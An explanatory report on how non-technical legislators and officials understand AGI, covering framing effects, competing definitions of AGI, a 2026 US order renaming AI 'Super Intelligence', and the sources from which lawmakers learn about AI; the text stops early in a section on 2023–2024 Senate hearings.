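# How non-technical decision-makers understand AGI, and how framing affects policy on advanced AI

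## What AGI, superintelligence and framing mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Experts have no agreed test for it, and they variously tell governments that it is imminent, distant, already here or too vague to be worth discussing. Governments still have to make policy on advanced AI, and most of the legislators, ministers, officials and staff who make it have no technical training in AI. This report calls those without such training "decision-makers", so the term excludes a minister with a doctorate in machine learning. How decision-makers understand a claim about AGI depends partly on what the words mean and partly on framing, which is the way a speaker presents a subject so that some aspects stand out more than others.

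### The basic terms

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) note in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* that even "artificial intelligence" has no universally accepted definition. Before asking some 3,000 Swiss residents where they would accept AI, they told everyone that AI is computer software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions, so that respondents would have the same thing in mind. This definition is adequate for most purposes. It also covers chatbots, which learn from an enormous body of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The name "artificial intelligence" comes from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College.

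A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so models lose the label as developers release better ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than AGI. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965, and Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term refers to an outcome rather than a kind of machine. Nuclear war could be an existential risk, and a person can expect superintelligence without expecting disaster.

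These are only the most common terms. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

As of December 2026, the best models do expert-level work in much of programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, and are less consistent elsewhere. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tested Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from the company Anthropic, against a deliberately limited standard for AGI: equalling most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on a computer. This standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which computer work is one task among many. Mollick concluded that the model "almost" meets it. The model still falls well behind people in important parts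 of many tasks, and these gaps have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple mistakes or invented facts. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, finds the effect on the wider economy surprisingly modest. Lawyers, architects and salespeople use AI, but it does not seem close to transforming their professions. Lee's explanation borrows from robotics, where a robot that learns to walk in a simulator may walk well on a real floor, but many other skills fail to carry over. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation organisation METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. People will probably underrate AI if their picture of it dates from 2024, and will overrate it if they read about its progress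 in mathematics and assume that law firms have changed just as much.

### Same facts, different words

"Framing" has two senses that are easily confused. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes the frame in communication, which is what a speaker puts forward, from the frame in thought, which is what a listener considers relevant. A framing effect occurs when the frame in communication changes the frame in thought.

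Speakers can frame an issue in two ways. In equivalence framing, they state the same facts in different words, as when one politician promises 95% employment and another warns of 5% unemployment. In emphasis framing, they stress different facts. Druckman's example is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which one speaker presents as a free speech issue and another as a public safety issue.

The classic demonstration of equivalence framing is a question about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at two North American universities to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and a separate group of 155 read them described as deaths.

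| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

The two rows describe identical programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, a third of 600. Someone might reasonably prefer either the certain option or the gamble, but on the face of it they should prefer the same one in both rows. Support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when only the wording changed.

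Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory. On this account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before. The word "saved" leads readers to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while "die" leads them to start from 600 people alive and count deaths as losses. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives a version of the theory in which value is proportional to the number of lives raised to the power 0.88. If one takes the stated probabilities at face value, 200 certain survivors are worth about 106 units and a one-third chance of 600 survivors about 93, so the certain option is more attractive. In the "die" version, 400 certain deaths count for about 195 units of loss and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths for about 186, so the gamble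 looks less bad. The theory also gives losses more weight than equal gains, but this doesn't change which option looks less bad because it multiplies both losses by the same amount.

The original result was unusually large. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% of people chose the certain option when they read about gains and 41% when they read about losses, a gap of 22 points. The effect is robust. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, found it among 88,181 people in 47 countries, and it was larger than in ordinary times. Yet it was unrelated to how far people reported following safety measures, which is a reason for caution about inferring a change in behaviour from a change in questionnaire answers.

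Researchers dispute whether the disease problem shows that people reason badly. The option "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and the framing effect disappears when experimenters add "and 400 people not saved". Kühberger interprets the effect as people sensibly treating a choice of words as information, because a speaker who talks about survivors seems to be recommending the programme. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) makes a similar point about politics. "Two-thirds of voters support the policy" and "one-third do not" are logically equivalent, but the choice between them suggests which side the speaker is on.

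Framing affects politicians as well as students. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) reports decision experiments in which framing strongly affected how sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel weighed risk. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019), the framing of a modified disease problem shifted the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States. Reminding them that voters could hold them to account also made them take more risks, but only if they wanted re-election.

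Real political choices, however, are usually associated with a party. Druckman gave students the disease problem, in some versions labelling the programmes as the Democrats' and the Republicans'. Without party labels, the wording moved support for the certain option by 44 points. The gap shrank to 15 points when that option carried the label of the student's own party, and to 11 when it carried the other party's. Students are not legislators, but the experiment suggests that the sponsor's party could easily matter more than the phrasing of an AI bill.

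### Different facts, and why AGI disputes turn on them

The disease problem is easy to adapt to AGI. "A 10% chance of catastrophe" and "a 90% chance of no catastrophe" are the same forecast, but a committee would probably react to them differently. Most arguments about AGI, however, differ in which facts they emphasize. One witness might truthfully describe what AI has done in mathematics, while another truthfully describes professions where little has changed. This is emphasis framing, and Brugman reports that it accounts for about nine in ten of the frames in political communication experiments.

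*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes three debates that show how much room there is to frame AI in different ways. The paper draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023, and on more than 370,000 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million social media posts. The first debate is about whether developers make AI by designing it from the top down or by letting abilities emerge as they add computing power. The second is about whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a mind, and the third is about whether to speed up or slow down development. In each debate, the opposing positions differ in meaning as well as wording.

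Definitions also frame the subject, even when they are accurate. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites research which found that AI researchers lean towards definitions based on technical function, while policymakers lean towards definitions based on human-like performance. The researchers who reported this difference suspect that defining AI by human-like performance primes policymakers to think about future threats.

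This is why it is harder to say whether a response to emphasis framing is right or wrong. In the disease problem, identical programmes should get identical answers. Druckman points out that someone who turns against the Klan rally after hearing about public safety has broken no such rule. They have taken another consideration into account, and may be right to do so. The same is true of a minister who becomes more favourable to AI regulation after a briefing on cyberattacks. The serious worry is manipulation. Druckman cites experiments in which people deliberately weighed the considerations a frame raised, instead of simply absorbing whatever they had heard most recently. This is somewhat reassuring, but a minister still cannot consider a fact that no witness mentions.

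### Four things that get called misunderstanding

An expert who complains that politicians do not understand AGI may be objecting to a factual error, a confusion of terms or a badly calibrated probability, all of which information can correct, or to a disagreement about values.

The simplest misunderstandings are errors of fact, such as an official's belief that AI cannot write working software or that it has already put most programmers out of work. Confusions of terms are easier to miss because everyone may be speaking accurately. If an executive says that AGI is close and means something like Mollick's standard of expert-level work at a computer, a minister who pictures a machine that can also nurse patients will overestimate what is coming. The minister can avoid this by asking what the executive means by AGI.

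Information can also improve people's probability estimates, but more slowly and less conclusively than it corrects their factual beliefs. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A legislator who treats AGI by 2030 as certain, or as impossible, is claiming more than anyone knows, and seeing the spread of expert forecasts should move them towards the middle. But AGI will arrive once or not at all, so no single outcome can prove that an estimate of 20% was wrong.

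Another briefing may not resolve a disagreement about values. Two legislators can accept the same evidence, definitions and odds and still disagree because only one of them would give up years of medical progress to reduce a small risk of catastrophe.

The four-way division is a working distinction, and actual disputes can fall into more than one category. A dispute over terminology, such as whether AGI must be able to do physical work, may also depend on whose jobs a person thinks the government should worry about. A senator who dismisses AGI as hype may not have seen a recent model, may be thinking of superintelligence, may put the odds very low, or may care more about harms that AI is causing now. Demonstrating a recent model would help a senator who hadn't seen one, but it wouldn't address a greater concern about current harms.

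## How definitions of AGI differ and why it matters for policy

A minister who asks AI companies what AGI means will get different answers. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind describes AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says people often think of AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026) observe in *Pathways to AGI* that none of these descriptions specifies which humans AI should be compared with. A system might have to beat the best person at each task, a person picked at random or some average of everybody, and those are very different tests.

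### Definitions based on money

OpenAI's charter definition is economic. To apply it, an assessor would have to list the work people do for pay, decide how much each kind is worth, and find out whether AI autonomously does most of it better than people do. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, working hours or wages, or whether manual work counts. If manual work does count, a system that works only on a computer could outperform every lawyer and programmer and still not be AGI.

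Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more concrete economic test, which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would say it had arrived once AI could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by their monetary value.

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft reportedly used a cruder measure, profit. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) cites press reports from December 2024 that the two companies had signed an agreement in 2023 under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered because Microsoft had no right to benefit from any AGI that OpenAI built, so a high threshold protected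 Microsoft. Profit is a poor measure of ability because it also depends on prices, costs and competition. A mediocre system could meet the threshold if it had no rivals, and a developer that gave away a brilliant system would not reach it.

The contract's AGI threshold no longer has any force. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, has traced how the contract changed. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process remained the same. On 27 April they announced new terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that these terms dropped the AGI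 clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030. With a great deal of money at stake, the companies replaced a definition of AGI with fixed dates, which a court can apply without deciding what counts as AGI.

### Definitions based on human abilities

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those behind very rare achievements. He has suggested testing whether a system that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, which don't include deriving general relativity. Hassabis and Legg could therefore agree about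 everything a system can do and still give a minister different answers about whether it is AGI.

Neither description includes a scoring method, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does. It defines AGI as AI with at least the range of mental abilities that a well-educated adult has, and at least the same skill in each. It takes ten domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2 points each. A total score of 100 means AGI.

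| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

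Both models are now well behind the frontier, so the totals are out of date, but they still show how the scoring works. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. Later improvements in mathematics add nothing to the score, because a model that proves new theorems earns the same 10 points as one that can do calculus like a well-educated adult. A person who reads about mathematical breakthroughs might therefore wrongly expect the AGI score to have risen sharply.

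The total can also hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for storing long-term memories would score 90, which sounds close to AGI, but it couldn't retain anything it learned in its first week in a job. It is also unsafe to extrapolate from the 30-point rise between the two models, because all of it came from seven domains and scores in the other three didn't change.

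Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth. This is reasonable, but someone more interested in scientific research would probably give reasoning more weight than hearing, and would get a different total from the same tests. The score also excludes physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues say it measures human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI and does not directly predict automation, so a labour minister should not read 57% as the share of jobs that AI can do.

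### One model under six definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines the much more permissive claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, this claim held only if AGI meant good performance on tasks. It failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' approach and under that of the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and says others still need to repeat the exercise.

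The table applies the permissive definition and the five described above to a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Mollick found "almost" equal to most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. The answers are inferences from Mollick's assessment and Lee's observations about the professions, not results of formal tests.

| Definition | Is Claude Fable 5.2 AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
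| Outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks | Yes | It does expert-level work in much of programming and mathematics |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Arguable | It does most kinds of computer work, but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Computer work is only one part of most jobs, and even there Mollick's verdict was "almost" |
| Hassabis's full range of abilities | No | One important gap is enough to fail |
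| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Probably not | It would need full marks in all ten domains |
| The $100 billion profit threshold | Cannot be applied | The contract concerned OpenAI's systems, and the clause has gone |

The "yes" depends heavily on the word "many". Changing it to "all" would make the answer "no" for the same model. An executive can use this vagueness without saying anything false. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, on the grounds that Claude codes about as well as Anthropic's top engineers. Elon Musk has claimed in litigation against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. A legislator who hears either claim should ask which tasks the speaker means and what the speaker stands to gain if people agree.

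### Would more evidence settle it?

Aguilera Briones thinks evidence alone will not end the argument, and draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Gallie argued that competent people keep disagreeing about words such as "art" and "democracy" because these words evaluate things as well as describe them. "Intelligence" is somewhat like this. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, their critics largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Another demonstration of the same kind would not have helped. Similarly, no experiment can establish that hearing deserves the same 10 points as reasoning.

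The choice of definition matters most for systems in the middle of the range. A chess program fails every definition above that can be applied to it. A system that could do everything people do, including manual work and learning a new job, would pass nearly all of them, and few people would care about the remaining disagreements. Evidence can change where a system is placed in this range, but the models that governments now have to make policy about are in the middle, so whether they count as AGI depends on the definition used.

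Definitions don't explain every disagreement about AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, find that substantial disagreement about timing and risk remains even among people who use the same definition. Some have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data. So a committee that gets its witnesses to agree on a definition will make the dispute clearer, but it shouldn't expect this to settle their disagreements about timing and risk.

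Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their field's guiding goal. Their main complaint is that the term gives a false impression that people share the same aims. They also argue that a vague goal makes scientific claims hard to refute and lets choices about values pass as technical ones. In their view, aiming for "generality" lets developers put off deciding what a tool is for and whom it should serve. They add that commercial incentives or luck can determine which goals researchers pursue, and that most of the people the technology will affect have no part in choosing them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals, with more disciplines and communities involved in setting them.

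Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out improving the definition of AGI and keeping it as a goal. But they argue that the word has acquired associations that a careful definition will not remove, so interested parties can project utopias or catastrophes onto it when they want more power or resources. This is a problem for governments because a minister is more likely to remember the word "AGI" than the footnote defining it.

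There is still a good case for keeping a rough term. Sarma and colleagues treat AGI as a family of related concepts, and point out that forecasts have moved earlier under several different definitions. A government can learn from that shift without choosing a definition. Contested concepts are also common in law. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves give privacy as an example, and note that disagreement about its meaning helps it adapt to new circumstances. Legislatures still regulate privacy by writing rules about specific things such as personal data, and the same approach seems sensible for AGI. The term is adequate for the title of a hearing, which only has to indicate the subject roughly, but a law that uses it to trigger a legal duty also needs to specify which test applies, who conducts it and who can change it.

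### What a definition changes in a government's plans

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still be talking about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when widely available products use it; and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The gaps between these events could be long, as with electricity, where productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first adoption. They could also be much shorter for software, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

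Different parts of government therefore need to watch for different things. A security agency has to worry about a dangerous capability as soon as it exists, even if only one company has it. A labour ministry can often wait for changes in employment and wages. Even a system that falls short of every definition above could help people attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. For this reason, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie their strictest safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities. If a law imposed safety duties only on AGI, those duties could take effect too late.

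RAND has also watched people make decisions under this kind of uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about an imaginary crisis, in which participants met under a simulated National Security Advisor and had to recommend a response to the President of the United States. They first learned that, according to American intelligence, the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company said it had crossed a performance threshold that represented AGI and asked for direct government support.

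The participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and wanted the government to have the expertise to do so. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was available, which depended on how they understood AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety risks than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

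Sarma and colleagues later wrote that recommendations "varied dramatically" with the definition and the assumed lead time. Predd and colleagues report this dependence in their list of takeaways, but don't say how large it was. The participants also brought their own definitions. Someone who already favoured confronting China may have been inclined to see AGI as a decisive weapon, in which case the definition was partly a result of the policy preference. An experiment that assigned definitions at random could separate the effect of the definition from that of existing preferences. Even so, the exercise shows how a disagreement about what AGI means can become a disagreement about whether to skip the normal safeguards on a decision.

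### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents would replace "artificial" with "super", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". He had been looking for a new name for AI amid protests over data centres and concern about jobs, and had polled his followers on Truth Social. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of these polls. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reports that Trump used the same speech to dismiss warnings about AI safety and to present the race with China as one that America had to win. He rejected international control of the technology and promised to encourage it, "not rein it in".

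The executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), followed a week later, on 29 September. Trump signed it after a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order requires every executive department and agency to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that is not a statute. Its stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. This history is doubtful, because the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, which is more than any current model does.

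Trump's complaint about the word "artificial" has some merit, since a listener who takes it to mean "fake" may well underrate the technology. But researchers already use his replacement, "superintelligence", for a system well beyond AGI. Walker found it unclear whether Trump meant to invoke that idea, and the White House did not immediately respond to a question about it.

The order's definition covers a much broader category. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. The executive branch's term "Super Intelligence" therefore applies to a spam filter, and also to Claude Fable 5.2, a model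 that fails most definitions of AGI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline at 28 November. Giella's account of 6 December still quotes the borrowed definition.

This is more confusing than an ordinary change of label. In the equivalence framing experiments that Druckman and others describe, the two wordings refer to the same facts, but here a reader may think the facts have changed. An official who reads that an agency has adopted "Super Intelligence" could reasonably conclude that it is running something cleverer than any human, when it may have bought software for sorting forms. Conversely, someone used to seeing the phrase on routine documents may not take a warning about actual superintelligence seriously. Senator Bernie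 Sanders's call in early December for a ban on superintelligence, read literally in the executive branch's terms, would have covered ordinary software such as spam filters.

Giella finds that agencies have mostly complied, but both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" now appear on their websites. The State Department's page about Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, describes it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. A Super Intelligence Task Force has issued guidance for companies on compliance. Even the web page for the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) about the order has a menu that includes "Lead the World in AI" and a link to AI.gov.

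Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but the order binds only the executive branch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 30 September telling state agencies to keep the old term whatever the federal government does. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted on 1 December that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near superintelligence. If Lieu is right, Congress will use the term for a handful of systems at most, while federal agencies use it for nearly everything they used to call AI.

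## How legislators learn about AGI and what they misunderstand

Members of Congress mostly learn about AGI second-hand because they have little time to read research papers or test new models. They hear about it from staff, witnesses, lobbyists, campaigners, think tanks, journalists, colleagues and now chatbots. A claim may pass through several of these sources before a vote, and any of them can easily drop its definitions, its date or a qualifier such as "might".

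### Small teams

García Martínez met parliamentarians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots for simple jobs, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but hardly anyone had much time for the subject. The same paper reports that British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) describes teams of two to five people. In an office that small, the person who prepares an MP for a debate on AGI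 may also be handling constituents' problems.

Congress has about 12,000 aides, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), but their average age is 27. In testimony to the House, Noveck (2025) said that committee staffs were roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, and that the in-house expertise of Congress's research, audit and budget agencies had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to defer less to federal agencies, and Noveck argued that this moved complicated regulatory questions from agency specialists to congressional offices.

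In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says aides often tell him that their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. These aides need someone to explain the subject quickly, and whoever explains it first has a good chance of shaping the office's view.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

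Congress used to employ its own technology analysts. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give early notice of the possible benefits and harms of new technologies. Committee chairs requested studies, and a bipartisan board of 12 legislators decided whether to approve them. The committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary. The office produced some 750 reports over 23 years. Their subjects included acid rain and the accuracy of polygraph tests (Moran, 2026, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*).

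Republican leaders proposed closing the Office of Technology Assessment as part of their promise to shrink the federal government. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties. The office closed on 29 September 1995, when its budget was $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

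The argument about duplication was only partly right. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *The OTA Legacy* that the General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programmes and the Congressional Research Service answered questions quickly, while its own analysis was deeper and more technical. The office was closing and had reason to praise its own work, but the division of labour it described is specific and plausible. Congress lost a group of specialists who answered to both parties, sold nothing and could spend time on one technology. Kevin Kosar, of the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that legislators need someone to help them understand "what they're not being told", and a lobbyist is unlikely to do that.

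Congress has since replaced part of what it lost. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar considers the team "better than nothing" but not equivalent to the old office. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes an outside study that recommended strengthening the two surviving agencies and adding a congressional science adviser. The study did not evaluate reopening the old office, because Congress had been building up the Government Accountability Office's technology work since 2002. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Congress stopped funding the old office without repealing the law that created it, so reopening it would require money but no new founding law. Zach Graves, also of the Foundation,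 thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year and would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less.

A revived Office of Technology Assessment could tell a congressional committee what a new model does and which of a company's claims lack evidence. It couldn't say when AGI will arrive, because experts disagree about that even when they share a definition. Producing studies quickly enough would also be difficult, though perhaps manageable. Germany kept its equivalent office and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

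### Lobbyists, campaigners and think tanks

Congress now relies on companies for much of the explanation it used to provide for itself. Moran writes in an opinion piece that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in total. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million. These sums cover lobbying on all subjects, so they overstate spending on AI, and overstate spending on AGI even more.

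Company experts often know more than anyone else in the room. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts and a large financial interest in the rules on chip sales. A briefing from such a company can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the reasons for stricter rules. Several parliamentarians and staff told García Martínez that they often hear about AI's benefits from technology firms that lobby them, and that they were glad to hear about the risks.

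Campaigners also choose what to leave out. García Martínez advises against filling a pitch with technical detail, because parliamentarians need an argument they can remember and repeat to constituents. This is sensible advice, but people who shorten an argument usually cut the qualifications first. García Martínez also bases the case for a ban on the claim that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". That prediction is disputed, and a parliamentarian who isn't told so may take it for an established finding.

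Campaigners' material can reach parliamentary debates quite directly. In a speech carried by Westminster Brief, an MP opening a debate on AI safety thanked three people for helping to prepare the speech. Two were from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and the third had written a book on extinction from superintelligence. The MP also encouraged colleagues to read PauseAI's briefing. Acknowledging the help was good practice because it let listeners know where some of the material came from. Many speeches draw on outside briefings without saying so.

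Think tanks tend to be more careful about uncertainty, but their findings are easy to simplify. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* presents Jim Mitre's testimony to Congress that AGI "might" gain enough autonomy to count as an independent actor and that the race to build it "could" cause instability. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Mitre asking what the government would do if a leading company announced a model equal to a million programmers. He was asking about preparedness, but someone who remembers only the million programmers would mistake the question for a forecast.

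Legislators can also hear only part of the range of views on AGI. CNAS (2025), a security policy think tank, complained that people often describe the AGI debate as optimists against "doomers", even though nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do. A legislator who has heard of only these two camps may not realise that someone can think AGI is distant and still want to prepare for it.

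### Hearings, newspapers and colleagues

What legislators learn about AGI can depend on which experts they hear. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened one session by quoting Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would redesign itself and supersede humans. It then took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wrote *Artificial Superintelligence*. In January 2026 Parliament's all-party group on AI, an informal group of interested members, discussed AGI with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who has long doubted that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. Both men are legitimate witnesses, but a member who attended only one of these meetings would have had a poor idea of how much experts disagree. The law firm CMS, which summarised the LeCun session (CMS, 2026), sits on the group's advisory board, so outside organisations can be involved in these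 meetings as well as report on them.

Journalists then select from what people said. In April 2026 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) quotes or paraphrases eight members. They raised government data in chatbots, fake pornography, energy use, the war with Iran and whether a model's "moral" behaviour might stop American forces from taking lethal action. One member called a company's automated factories the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had seen. Another, Eli Crane, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". The headline featured fears of "destruction". This fairly described the mood, since Min also feared a revolution and another member imagined the house on fire, but it gives little sense of how practical most of the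 questions were.

Press coverage influences legislators partly because it suggests what their voters care about. García Martínez takes recent articles to meetings and finds that parliamentarians usually ask to keep them. This influence is a form of agenda-setting, the process that determines which problems get policymakers' attention. An article can make AI a higher priority for legislators without improving their understanding of it.

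Colleagues have a similar influence. García Martínez reports that once 40 to 50 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign, supporters began introducing others, who found it easier to get involved because people they trusted already had. Busy people reasonably rely on colleagues' judgement, but if 50 members have all heard the same briefing, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 members who had each investigated independently.

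### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined what senators and witnesses told each other in six hearings on the oversight of AI, held by a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach used thematic analysis, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them into recurring themes.

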